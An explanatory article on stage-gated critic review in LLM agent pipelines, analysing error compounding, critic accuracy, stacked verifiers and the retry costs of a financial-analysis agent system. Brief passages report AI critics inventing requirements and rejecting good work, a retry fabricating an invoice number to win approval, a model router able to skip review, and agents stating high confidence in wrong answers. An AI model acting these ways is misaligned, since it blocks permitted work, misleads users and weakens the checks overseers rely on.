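# Stage-gated critic review in LLM agent pipelines: error containment, latency and cost

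## How a stage gate works in an agent pipeline

In stage-gated critic review, one AI agent's work moves on only after a separate component, the critic, has approved it. The point where the work waits for approval is called the stage gate. The agent that does the work, the producer, might make a plan, a piece of code, a chart or an answer. If the critic approves it, it goes to the next stage or to the user. Otherwise, the producer tries again, and the user never sees the rejected draft. Each review and each new attempt requires more model calls, which increase the inference cost (measured in tokens, credits or money) and the latency, the time from the request to the delivered result.

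Large language models (LLMs) are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) describes an LLM agent as a language model in a control loop: it receives a goal, calls tools such as a search engine or a database, reads the results, and continues until it decides it has finished. Ordinary program code, known as the harness, builds the model's input and runs the tools. A pipeline joins several stages of such work, so that the output of one becomes the input of the next. In a pipeline for financial reports, one agent might plan the analysis, another write the database queries, and a third draw the charts.

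### Why errors compound

If a task takes ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If each step is more reliable, the same problem appears in longer tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that at 99% per step, the chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 69 steps.

This arithmetic assumes that steps fail independently and that errors are never repaired, but real agents can do better or worse than it predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested models on chains of up to 20 dependent software tasks. One model, GPT-5.5, passed 94.9% of the tasks singly, which predicts a completion rate of about 35% for a chain of 20. Its actual rate was 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which did not re-check every intermediate step. Another part probably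 arises because a model that copes with the early tasks in a given setting tends to cope with the later ones too. In contrast, *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after a first error.

In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord modelled agents as having a constant chance of failure at every moment. He later concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that this chance falls as a task proceeds. His finding is compatible with falling accuracy per step, because his rate covers only runs that have survived so far, while the accuracy figures also count the steps that follow a mistake. Clean runs may well tend to stay clean, and runs that go wrong to get worse.

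Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show how much depends on what happens after the first error. Each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each step taken with an error present has a 5% chance of ruining the run for good. With no recovery, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If each step also has a 25% chance of removing an existing error, about six in ten survive. These parameters are invented, but the researchers also had a language model annotate 95 real failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The error typically entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. These figures show that an error can be noticed without being stopped, but they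 can't show how often warnings work, because a sample of failures leaves out any run that a timely warning rescued.

### Tool chaining and sub-agent designs

In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) sort agent designs by where errors get caught. They work at Isotopes AI, which builds a stage-gated system, so they have a stake in the comparison, but the distinctions are useful.

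In tool chaining, a single agent reasons, calls a tool, reads the result, and reasons again, perhaps dozens of times. This is the simplest and cheapest design, and most assistants that call tools use it. Any checking is self-review, in which the model that produced the work also reviews it, and an early error the model misses carries into every later step.

In a sub-agent design, a parent agent splits the task among child agents that work in parallel, then merges their results. This saves time when the parts are independent, as when ten agents search ten databases. It works less well when the parts depend on shared assumptions, because the child agents cannot see each other's work. If one assumes the fiscal year ends in December and another assumes March, the parent receives incompatible figures with no indication of why they differ. A pipeline can combine this design with stage gates, for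 example by running sub-agents in parallel within a stage and reviewing the merged result before it leaves the stage.

### One piece of work, from criteria to verdict

Afoud and Wu follow a software repair through their proposed architecture, which they have only partly built, in a small pilot on question answering. In their example, a user reports that a program's timestamps lose their timezone offset. Before anyone writes code, the pipeline needs acceptance criteria, which state what will count as success. In this case, a test that currently fails must pass, and all the existing tests must keep passing. In the Isotopes system, a planning agent writes the criteria into the plan, and a person must approve the plan before work starts. Setting the criteria in advance matters because it is easy to bend a standard to fit an existing draft.

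The plan calls for changes to two files, one that writes timestamps and one that reads them. The producer drafts an edit to one file. A program then checks whether the edit can be applied, the file is still valid code, and the tests for that file pass. If the edit cannot be applied, the verdict is a rejection, and the producer makes a retry, which is a new attempt with the reason for the rejection attached.

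Suppose the next version passes, but the full test suite then shows three failures in code that expected the old timestamp format. The edits are correct individually but don't work together because of how the plan divided the task, so sending the work back to the writer of the latest edit would not help. Instead, the pipeline returns to the planning stage and redoes only the edits that depend on the revised part of the plan.

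When all the tests pass, a language model judges whether the change fixes the reported problem or merely satisfies the test, since no program can settle that question. If it approves, the user gets the repair. If the same check rejects an edit three times, the run stops, keeps the work that has already passed, and reports which edit failed and why. Other systems escalate at this point by handing the work to a stronger model or a person. The Isotopes system does both. It uses larger models when the standard agents fail, and sends the task back to the user for a new plan when rejections persist.

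### What makes a verdict binding

A critic that only comments leaves the producer free to carry on regardless. Afoud and Wu count a check as verification only if it meets four conditions:

- Externality: the verdict comes from a component other than the one that produced the work.
- Authority: the controlling program enforces the verdict, so the producer cannot treat it as advice.
- Pairing: each verifier inspects work at exactly one level of the specification, such as a single step, the division into steps, or the final answer. A rejection then shows where the fault entered and how much to redo.
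- Bounded termination: each level has a finite budget of rejections. When the budget runs out, the system declines to answer and names the level that failed, instead of delivering its best remaining draft.

Externality is the easiest of these conditions to meet formally without serving its purpose. A fresh call to the same model, with restricted input, counts as a separate component. Afoud and Wu used this arrangement in their pilot and concede that it violates the condition "in spirit while satisfying it in letter".

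They reserve the word "gate" for deterministic checks made by ordinary program logic, such as a compiler, a test of the data format or a comparison of two numbers. They call a critic a "judge" when it is a language model call. In the wider sense, a stage gate is any point that work can pass only with approval from a program or a model.

A deterministic check needs no model call and gives the same verdict on the same work every time, but that verdict can be wrong. For example, a check that an invoice total is a number will pass an incorrect total. A model critic can judge meaning, but it requires a model call and its mistakes are less predictable. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) identifies two main patterns in the errors of leading models used as verifiers. Sometimes the model takes fragmentary evidence as proof that the work fully meets a requirement,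 which lets bad work through. Sometimes it adds requirements that nobody set, which sends good work back. Afoud and Wu therefore run the deterministic checks first and use model calls only on work that has passed them. This order fits their pilot, where deterministic checks produced eight of the nine corrections.

### Counting verdicts on 100 drafts

A draft can be right or wrong, and the critic can accept or reject it, which gives four outcomes. Take an invented example of 100 drafts, 60 right and 40 wrong:

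| | Critic accepts | Critic rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right drafts (60) | 54 | 6 |
| Wrong drafts (40) | 10 | 30 |

Recall is the share of wrong work that the critic rejects, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The false rejection rate is the share of right work that the critic rejects, here 6 of 60, or 10%. Of the 64 approved drafts, 54 are right, or about 84%. This is better than the producer's 60% without review, but approval is still far from a guarantee that a draft is correct.

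The 36 rejected drafts go back for a retry. Suppose the retry repairs 15 of the 30 wrong drafts, making them right, and damages 1 of the 6 right drafts, making it wrong. The second batch then holds 20 right drafts and 16 wrong ones. If the critic performs as before, it approves 18 of the right drafts and 4 of the wrong ones, and the remaining 14 go to a person. Across both rounds, the pipeline has approved 86 drafts, 14 of them wrong. Without the gate, 40 wrong drafts would have reached the user. The gate required 136 reviews and 36 extra drafts.

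A formula in *Odds Law* (2026) gives the same result for the first round. The odds that accepted work is right equal the odds before review, multiplied by the rate at which the critic accepts right work and divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong work. The starting odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The critic accepts 90% of right drafts and 25% of wrong ones, a ratio of 3.6, so the odds after review are 5.4 to 1. The formula assumes that the critic's errors are independent of the producer's. It also shows that the reliability of an approval depends on the producer. If the same critic reviews a weak producer's work, with only 20 right drafts in 100, it approves 18 right drafts and 20 wrong ones, so more than half of the approved work is wrong.

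Raising recall usually means rejecting more good work. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested models on finding steps missing from a chain of reasoning. With a generic prompt, they caught 31% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of sound chains. A prompt that listed types of error raised the share caught to 79% with no increase in false flags. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions caught 90% but flagged half of the sound chains.

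When a critic rejects a correct answer, the retry can introduce an error, which the critic may then approve. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, writes that rejected correct answers "cost throughput, not precision". This is true of the rejection itself, but not always of the retry.

None of these rates can be calculated from the critic's log alone, because it records which drafts were accepted or rejected but not which were correct. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes systems in which metrics based on the verifier held steady or improved while errors accumulated among the cases the verifier could not detect. Measuring recall or the false rejection rate requires an outside standard, such as known answers or expert review.

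### Several gates and the Swiss cheese model

No critic catches everything, so designers often stack several. The usual justification comes from research on accidents. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) compared the safeguards in hospitals, power plants and aircraft to slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice is a barrier and each hole is a weakness in it. Some holes come from mistakes made on the spot and others from earlier decisions about design, staffing or procedure, and they keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm because the next slice stops the hazard, but an accident happens when holes in many slices line up for a moment. The model doesn't show how best to improve such a system. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) reports a survey of 85 professionals who knew the model well, in which 89% agreed that plugging a hole would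 make care safer, but only 32% said the same of adding a slice.

For a pipeline, adding a slice means adding a critic, and it helps only if the layers fail on different errors. In Han's calculation, half of all drafts are right, and each critic passes all right work and catches 70% of wrong work. If five such critics fail independently, 99.8% of the work that passes all five is right. If their verdicts on wrong drafts are moderately correlated (0.3, where 1 would mean that they always agree), the figure falls to 95.3%, and about 20 times as many wrong drafts get through. This happens because the errors that reach the fifth critic are ones that four similar critics missed, so the fifth is more likely to miss them too. If one in ten wrong drafts has an error that no critic can detect, at most about 91% of the approved work in this example can be right, however many critics are added.

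Evidence suggests that models miss some of the same errors, and that a model is especially likely to miss its own. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models each judged the wrong answers that all six had given to questions about medical images, without being told which model wrote each answer. The models were more likely to accept a wrong answer when it was their own, even after adjusting for each model's overall leniency. Errors overlap less between different models. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by an average of 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks.

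Using two different models as reviewers can catch errors that repeated reviews by one model miss. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. The reviewers also differed in ability, so some of the gain may come from using a better model rather than just a different one.

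## A financial analysis system in which critics can veto work

Isotopes AI offers an agent called Aidnn that answers business questions from a company's own records, such as databases, spreadsheets and accounting software. Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues described its architecture in January 2026 and reported results from 522 sessions with real users. The sessions show how stage gates behave on work that people wanted done, but the results need careful reading because nobody had an answer key for that work. According to Dataconomy (2025), Gopal Vijayaraghavan and Prasanth Jayachandran are two of the three co-founders of Isotopes AI, so they were evaluating their own company's product.

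### From a request to an approved plan

The system has more than 50 specialised agents. For each request, a planning agent works out which data and expertise the task needs, divides the task into steps, records their dependencies, and chooses a team of agents. It also writes the acceptance criteria, which for an invoice task might include that every invoice has a number, a date and an amount. A plan critic checks that data can flow from each step to the next, that the plan serves the user's goal, and that it respects the rules of the domain. The plan and its criteria then go to the user for approval.

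This approval matters because the critics will later judge everything against the plan. If the user wanted figures by fiscal year but approved a plan that uses calendar years, the critics may well pass figures that are calculated correctly but cover the wrong periods.

After the user approves the plan, writer agents produce code, each for one kind of source, such as a Snowflake database or an Excel file. A separate executor runs the code on a remote machine. The models receive only a description of the columns, a summary and some sample rows. This keeps confidential records out of the models' input and lets the system work on tables too large for a model to read. Each figure in the answer comes from code that ran on the real data, so an auditor can trace it back. However, a critic may have less information with which to find errors. For example, one misread amount in a table of 4,000 rows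 may not be noticeable in a summary.

The team's discussions and failed attempts also stay within the team. If a step takes three tries, the managing agent receives only the approved version. The system stores general lessons from the failures for future use, but otherwise the planning agents work from a short record without the failed attempts, so they get no warning that a result was hard to produce.

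### Vetoes, retries and escalation

Writers and executors cannot declare their own work finished, even if it passes automated tests. A code critic reviews the code and its results for faulty logic, misused APIs and security problems. If a step produces a chart, a chart critic checks things such as the chart type and axes. An output critic then compares the team's result with the user's request and the acceptance criteria. Any one critic can veto the work, and the others can't outvote it. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues compare the critics to auditors who can each halt a release over a different kind of violation.

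After a veto, the team that did the work tries again under the same plan. This costs less than planning again and keeps the criteria fixed. Retrying is the wrong response when the plan is at fault, as in Afoud and Wu's timestamp example. The Isotopes system has a plan critic to catch bad plans early, but a fault it misses may become apparent only after repeated rejections.

Some problems go beyond the team:

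| What happens | Where the work goes |
|---|---|
| The standard agents fail, or critics disagree | Larger, more capable models |
| The critics keep rejecting the team's work | The user, for a new plan |
| The work breaks a policy, security or compliance rule | The user, at once, for explicit approval |
| Critics reject the work for reasons that conflict | A person, who settles the conflict |

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues do not state how many rejections it takes to trigger a new plan. The limit can't be very strict, since 109 of the 522 sessions went through six or more extra rounds. The rules for disagreement between critics remain untested, because no critic approved work that another rejected in any of the 522 sessions. The researchers attribute this lack of disagreement to the critics judging different aspects of the work.

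### Why a program does the routing

A finite-state machine, built from ordinary program logic, determines where the work goes next. It consists of a list of possible states, such as "awaiting code review", and fixed rules for moving between them. The researchers write that the component that carries out the plan "never asks an LLM 'what's next.'"

Many agent frameworks ask a language model to choose the next step. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) explains why this can go wrong: the model samples every output from a probability distribution, including its decisions to repeat a step, take a branch or stop. Routing errors then compound over a long task, just as errors in the work do. A model in charge of routing might stop after nine files out of ten, or skip a review and leave the critic unable to block the work.

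Program routing does not make the whole run predictable, because one model writes the plan that the program follows and another gives the verdicts that determine the next state. If the code critic approves a faulty draft, the program passes it on. Fixed routing also suits tasks like invoice matching, which involves much the same stages every time, better than open-ended investigations, where the best next step may depend on what the last one found.

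Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report no version of the system in which a model did the routing, so it is hard to tell how much the routing contributes to the Isotopes results. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026) notes that existing agent systems do not isolate the effect of the control method either, and describes an experiment on translating old business software in which only the control method varies.

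### Writers and critics from different vendors

The Isotopes writers and critics run on models from different companies. This should reduce the overlap between their errors, but perhaps by less than the design suggests.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. Agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company, and about 5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy. In a second set of 349 models, the company mattered more than accuracy, though more accurate models still shared more of their errors.

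The pattern is stronger in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models pick the better of two responses in 400 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Across all six leading models, the average correlation was almost the same for pairs from different companies (0.42) as for pairs of Google's Gemini models (0.40). It fell to 0.07 when a leading model was paired with a small open-weight model. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, so a critic whose errors are more independent could also be much less accurate.

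These experiments tested models that judged the same material side by side, not models that reviewed each other's code. Still, they suggest that a difference in capability may do more than a difference in vendor to keep models from making the same errors. The Isotopes system starts with both differences. Its writers use fast, cheap models for routine work, and its critics use more capable ones. After a critic rejects the work, the writer can switch to a stronger model. That model should make fewer mistakes, but the critic may be more likely to share the ones that remain. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report no trial with writers and critics from the same vendor, so the benefit of mixing vendors in their system is unknown.

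### Nine invoices and an expense report

The researchers illustrate the process with a routine accounting task, matching a company's invoices for the first quarter of 2025 against the expenses in its books. The nine invoices were PDF files from a healthcare company, a telecommunications company and a cloud computing company. The expense report came from QuickBooks Online, an accounting program. Matching them is complicated because vendors' names vary between documents, a company may pay a single bill in parts, and the date on an invoice often differs from the payment date.

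The planner divided the task into eight steps. The first three ran in parallel, each extracting data from one vendor's invoices. The fourth read the expense report, the fifth combined the invoices, and the sixth standardised the vendors' names. The seventh did the matching. It required a similarity of at least 0.85 between names, amounts within one cent of each other and dates within seven days, and it added up split payments. The eighth wrote out the results.

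The code critic found a problem in each of the three extraction steps:

| Invoices | Missing field | Attempts until approval | Likely result if nobody noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Invoice number | 4 | A broken audit trail, and no way to detect duplicates |
| Telecommunications | Date of issue | 2 | Expenses in the wrong accounting period |
| Cloud computing | Total in US dollars | 2 | Empty amounts in later calculations |

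The other five steps passed on the first attempt. There were 13 attempts in all, five of them retries. The final result matched eight of the nine invoices, worth $4,678.25. The ninth, for $425, had no matching payment in the books. The system labelled it as awaiting payment because it was recent, and the researchers confirm that the payment fell in the next period.

Without the critic, the extraction code would have produced tables with the right columns but gaps in important places. The later steps would have run without an error message and returned a plausible but wrong match rate. The stage gate caught the kind of early, silent fault it should contain.

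The example is weaker as evidence for a model critic, because all three faults were empty fields, which a deterministic check could have caught with a few lines of code. A model critic would have been more useful if, for example, the code had read the due date as the date of issue.

The match rate of eight in nine does not measure accuracy either, because even a perfect system would leave an unpaid invoice unmatched, and a careless one could reach nine out of nine by accepting a false match. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues later compare their system with a single agent on what they call the identical task, and there they treat a $40 discrepancy as the correct finding. Their description of this run does not mention that discrepancy, so it is unclear whether the system found it here.

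### The results of 522 sessions

The production data cover 522 sessions of financial analysis, which ended as follows:

| Outcome | Sessions | Share of all sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every critic the first time | 130 | 24.9% |
| Recovered through the code critic | 337 | 64.6% |
| Recovered through the chart critic | 7 | 1.3% |
| Recovered through the output critic | 7 | 1.3% |
| Passed the critics, but the user rejected the result | 41 | 7.9% |

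The code and chart critics form what the researchers call the inner loop. Of the 392 sessions that did not pass the first time, 344 (87.8%) recovered there. The output critic recovered 7 of the remaining 48 (14.6%). These are counts of sessions, not errors, so the invoice task, with its three faults and five retries, would count as one recovery, as would a session with a single misspelt column name.

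From these figures, Vijayaraghavan and colleagues calculate the chance that an error escapes every critic and reaches the user:

0.75 × 0.122 × 0.854 = 0.078

The first number is the share of sessions with an error, the second is the share of those that the inner loop fails to recover, and the third is the share of the remainder that the output critic fails to recover. The researchers say this calculation assumes conditional independence between the layers, meaning that an error is equally likely to get past the output critic whether or not it has already got past the inner loop. They call this a convenient approximation that they have not proved.

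They also point out that the result matches the 7.9% of sessions that users rejected. The two figures have to match, apart from rounding, because the output critic's rate comes only from sessions that had already passed the inner loop. The three factors are therefore 392/522, 48/392 and 41/48, and their product is 41/522, which is the rejection rate. This calculation would give the same answer however strongly the critics' errors were correlated, so the match is not evidence for or against their independence.

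The researchers estimate that a fourth critic as effective as the output critic would cut the share of rejected sessions from 7.9% to 6.7%, saving only six sessions, and conclude that three critics are the best balance. The estimate assumes independence, meaning that the new critic would still catch 14.6% of the errors that the other three had missed. It would catch fewer if it had the same blind spots, and might catch many more if it had information that the others lacked, such as the company's accounting policies.

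The researchers cite the lack of overlap between the code and chart critics as further support for the Swiss cheese model. Of the 392 sessions, 385 involved the code critic, 7 involved the chart critic, and none involved both. But these critics have different jobs. The chart critic has little opportunity to catch a faulty database query, so the lack of overlap shows that the work is well divided, not that one critic catches what another misses. For the same reason, the chart critic's reported "catch rate" of 1.8% doesn't measure its recall, and it may have caught every bad chart. Testing whether the layers back each other up would require giving several critics the same faulty work and counting the faults that all of them missed. The output critic is the closest to a backup because it reviews work that the inner loop has approved, but it recovered only about one in seven of the sessions that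 still had a problem.

### What "over 90%" interception means

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report "over 90% internal error interception prior to user exposure". The exact figure is 92.1% (481 of 522 sessions), but it includes the 130 sessions that passed the first time, in which the critics had intercepted nothing. Critics that never caught an error would still have scored 24.9% by this measure. Of the 392 sessions that needed correction, 351 (89.5%) recovered.

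The difference is small here because so few sessions passed the first time, but with a better producer it could be large. If 400 of the 522 sessions had passed the first time and the critics had recovered only half of the other 122, the same measure would still have been 88%.

A bigger problem is that the researchers count every rejection by a critic as an error in both percentages. This gives an error rate of 75% without review, and so an improvement of 67 percentage points. But some of the rejected drafts had syntax errors or misused a software interface. An ordinary tool-chaining agent often gets an error message in such cases and fixes the code itself, so not all of these drafts would have become wrong answers. In the researchers' test on the invoice task, a single agent without critics was wrong in four of ten trials. One task can't represent 522 varied sessions, but the result suggests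 that 75% overestimates how often users would have received wrong answers without review.

A result also counts as correct in these percentages if the user did not reject it. But business users can easily miss faults in an analysis, as Virk and Liu (2025) found in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*. They showed ten marketing and sales professionals a model's answers to eight data analysis tasks, with a plain-language account of the method. They warned the participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus to those best at finding shortcomings. In one task, the model was supposed to find the effect of the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of the ten noticed. No serious flaw was obvious to everyone, and some went entirely unnoticed.

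The study was small, and its participants worked with a made-up company's data. People who use the Isotopes system on their own accounts may recognise a wrong total more easily, but they get no bonus for finding faults and see no note beside each answer reminding them to look. The count of 41 could also be too high, because some users rejected work over taste, such as the colours of a chart or the length of an explanation.

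Users rejected 41 of the 392 sessions with retries and none of the 130 that passed the first time. Easy tasks may be more likely both to pass at once and to satisfy the user, or the researchers may have counted a session as a first-time pass only if the user accepted it. If the pattern is real, the number of retries is a useful warning sign, and the system could show it to the user or send results that needed retries for closer review. At present, the system hides retries even from the managing agent.

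Vijayaraghavan and colleagues regard the 7.9% as a practical floor for automated review. They say the remaining problems depend on information the critics lacked: what the user meant, what the user would like, or how a particular industry treats an unusual case. The floor may hold for these critics, but some of the missing information is obtainable. In 30 sessions the system detected that information was missing and asked the user for it before continuing. Better questions at the planning stage, or written rules on things like fiscal years, might prevent some of the rejections that the researchers consider unavoidable.

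They are more open about not having measured false rejections, which they could not do because production data have no labels showing which drafts were correct. This could matter, because Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that models frequently judged correct code to be faulty, and did so more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. The models in that study could not see the code run, but the Isotopes critics can, so the problem may be less severe in Isotopes.

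A rough calculation shows how much the headline figure depends on these unknowns. Suppose that in 100 of the 351 recovered sessions, the work was already right when the critic rejected it. Then 292 sessions had a real error, and 251 of them (86%) recovered. If 41 of those 251 still contained a mistake that the user failed to notice, the true figure would be 210 of 292, or 72%. Both assumptions are invented, and the real numbers could be better or worse.

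The researchers answer that retries alone correct a critic's false rejections, because "subsequent iterations converge toward approval". This is plausible when the critic's mistake is temporary and the writer resubmits nearly the same work. But a retry can also damage good work. For example, if a receipt has no invoice number, the writer correctly leaves that field empty. If the critic rejects the empty field, the writer might fill it with a customer reference from elsewhere on the page. If the critic then approves the change, the process has converged on a false invoice number, which enters the accounts.

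The researchers suggest using labelled data to measure false rejections. The same data could test whether retries correct them. Accountants could judge a sample of rejected drafts without knowing the critic's verdict, then judge the versions that the critic finally approved. The first judgements would show how often the critic was wrong to reject a draft, and comparing them with the second would show how often a retry damaged correct work. The system already saves its agents' state at each decision point so that users can return to an earlier stage. With customers' permission, those saved states might supply the drafts.

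## What the retries cost in the financial analysis system

The customer pays for every retry, whether or not the critic was right to ask for it. Isotopes AI charges for its agent's work in credits, and Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report the credits and processing time for the 392 sessions that needed at least one retry. They count everything after the first iteration as the cost of recovery, and sort the sessions into three levels by the number of extra iterations:

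| Extra iterations | Sessions | Total credits | Credits for retries | Retries as share of total | Retry credits per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 157 | 3,504.5 | 686.8 | 19.6% | 4.4 |
| 3–5 | 126 | 5,756.4 | 1,831.2 | 31.8% | 14.5 |
| 6 or more | 109 | 11,065.0 | 5,324.1 | 48.1% | 48.8 |
| All | 392 | 20,325.9 | 7,842.1 | 38.6% | 20.0 |

The time figures cover active processing and leave out gaps of more than 30 seconds when the user was idle:

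| Extra iterations | Total hours | Hours for retries | Retries as share of total | Retry minutes per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 12.3 | 1.2 | 10.0% | 0.5 |
| 3–5 | 14.4 | 3.1 | 21.6% | 1.5 |
| 6 or more | 26.0 | 7.1 | 27.4% | 3.9 |
| All | 52.7 | 11.5 | 21.8% | 1.8 |

On average, a session with retries used 52 credits and took about eight minutes. The retries accounted for 20 of those credits and just under two of those minutes.

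### What the 38.6% measures

Retries accounted for 38.6% of the final bill, a share the researchers call "computational overhead". They used 7,842 of the 20,326 credits, adding 63% to the 12,484 spent on first iterations. A customer who budgeted 100 credits for first iterations and another 38.6% for retries would therefore set aside 139 credits but get a bill for 163. Retries also took 21.8% of the total time, adding 28% to the 41.2 hours of the first pass.

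Retries took a larger share of the credits than of the time because a minute of retrying cost more than twice as much as a minute of first-pass work. The researchers explain that model calls dominate the cost, while running the code is fast. The switch to stronger models after a rejection probably contributes too. An hour of retries cost roughly 570 credits in the shortest sessions and 750 in the longest, which is consistent with harder cases using more expensive models.

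The 63% understates the cost of review because it omits the critic's first verdict on each piece of work, which is counted as part of the ordinary first iteration. Two studies of software agents suggest that reviewing work can use a lot of tokens. In *Tokenomics*, Salim and Khatoonabadi (2026) traced 30 small projects built by ChatDev, a system of agents that imitates a software company. The code review stage, in which a programmer agent and a reviewer agent discuss and revise the code, took 59.4% of the tokens on average, against 8.6% for writing the first version. That stage includes both criticism and rewriting. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) measured the two separately for 465 code changes written by agents. Review took about 85% of the tokens, and fixes took about one in seven.

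The Isotopes critics may process less data, since they never receive whole tables. But if their first verdicts made up a fifth of the first-iteration credits, the same work without review would have cost about 10,000 credits, and review with its retries would have doubled the cost.

Other omissions make the retries look more expensive than they were. The accounts don't report how many credits were used by the 130 sessions that passed the first time. If each of those cost between 18 credits (the average first iteration at the lowest level) and 32 (the average across all 392), the retries added only about 50% to first-iteration spending across all 522 sessions. Some of the retries also fixed coding errors that a tool-chaining agent would have had to use credits to fix even without a critic.

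### The long tail, and what a cap would do

Spending on retries was very uneven. The 109 sessions with six or more extra iterations were 28% of the group but used 68% of the recovery credits. The 157 sessions at the lowest level were 40% of the group and used 9%. A session at the highest level used 11 times as many recovery credits as one at the lowest.

Part of this difference comes from the size of the tasks. In the sessions with the most retries, the first iteration cost an average of 53 credits, about three times the 18 credits it cost in those with the fewest, before any critic had rejected anything. Some of the sessions with the most retries may have had long plans in which many steps each needed one more attempt, much as the five retries in the invoice task were spread over three steps. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues do not explain whether they count extra iterations across the whole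 session or only in the step that needed the most.

Stopping after five extra iterations and returning the task to the user would save roughly 2,000 to 3,300 credits, or 10% to 16% of what all 392 sessions cost. This is much less than the 5,324 credits that the longest sessions spent on retries, because the system would still pay for the first five. The researchers do not give a price per iteration, so this is a rough estimate based on the middle level. If its sessions averaged four extra iterations, each cost about 3.6 credits, and at that price the cap would save about 3,300 credits. If iterations cost more in the longest sessions, in proportion to their more expensive first iterations, the cap would save about 2,000.

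The cap would also interrupt many sessions that ended well. Users rejected the results of 41 sessions, and the accounts do not show at which level. Even if all 41 were among the 109 longest, users accepted the results of the other 68. The success rate across all 522 sessions would therefore fall from 92% to between 71% and 79%, unless a new plan led some of the interrupted sessions to succeed. The cap would save between 18 and 49 credits for each success lost. Customers were already paying about 100 credits for a session of this length, so on these figures a cap at five does not seem worthwhile.

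A lower cap would save more, but it would also cut off the retries most likely to work. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) explains why later attempts tend to succeed less often. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success on each, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. After one attempt at every task, nine in ten of the unfinished tasks are hard, so the second attempt succeeds less often even though the agent is equally capable.

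Huang then used recorded runs of OpenHands, a coding agent, on 500 real software problems to calculate what each extra attempt would buy:

| Attempts allowed | Tasks completed | Average cost per task | Cost of each additional completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.42 | – |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.61 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $0.77 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $0.93 | $10.14 |

With four attempts allowed, the average cost per completed task was $1.32, but the last completions cost more than $10 each. Those completions could still be worth buying if the user values a finished task at more than that.

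In Huang's calculation each attempt starts from scratch, whereas an Isotopes writer gets the critic's comments. That feedback should make a retry more productive, but in other experiments the gains still came mostly from the early rounds. *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, a 2026 study of code repair, gave seven models repeated chances to fix their own programs. The first repair brought the largest gain for every model, and the first two rounds produced most of the total gain. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a separate critic checked coding agents' work on a set of command-line tasks. Accuracy was 62.7% with one round of review, 65.6% with two and 66.1% with four.

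A pipeline could also check for signs that a producer is stuck, instead of counting attempts. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models up to eight chances to revise short texts. After each attempt, a program gave the model exact feedback on the requirements the text still broke, such as how many words to cut. Failed runs often repeated an earlier draft exactly, and runs were much less likely to succeed after such a repeat. A deterministic check could detect an identical draft with very little computation and escalate at once. For a system like the Isotopes one, that rule might save money on hopeless cases without interrupting a long but productive session.

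### The trials against a single agent

The retries are worth their cost only if a cheaper design would have done worse. To test this, Vijayaraghavan and colleagues gave the invoice task to a single agent running on an unnamed leading model and repeated it with identical inputs. The correct finding was a $40 discrepancy.

| Design | Runs | Right at the end | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10 | 6 | 1–2 minutes |
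| Single agent, asked to verify an answer that was right | 5 | 2 | 2–3 minutes |
| Gated system | 20 | 18 | 4.2 minutes |

Three of the single agent's four wrong runs gave a wrong amount, and the fourth reported no discrepancy. The model's stated confidence was high every time, so a user could not have told the wrong answers from the right ones.

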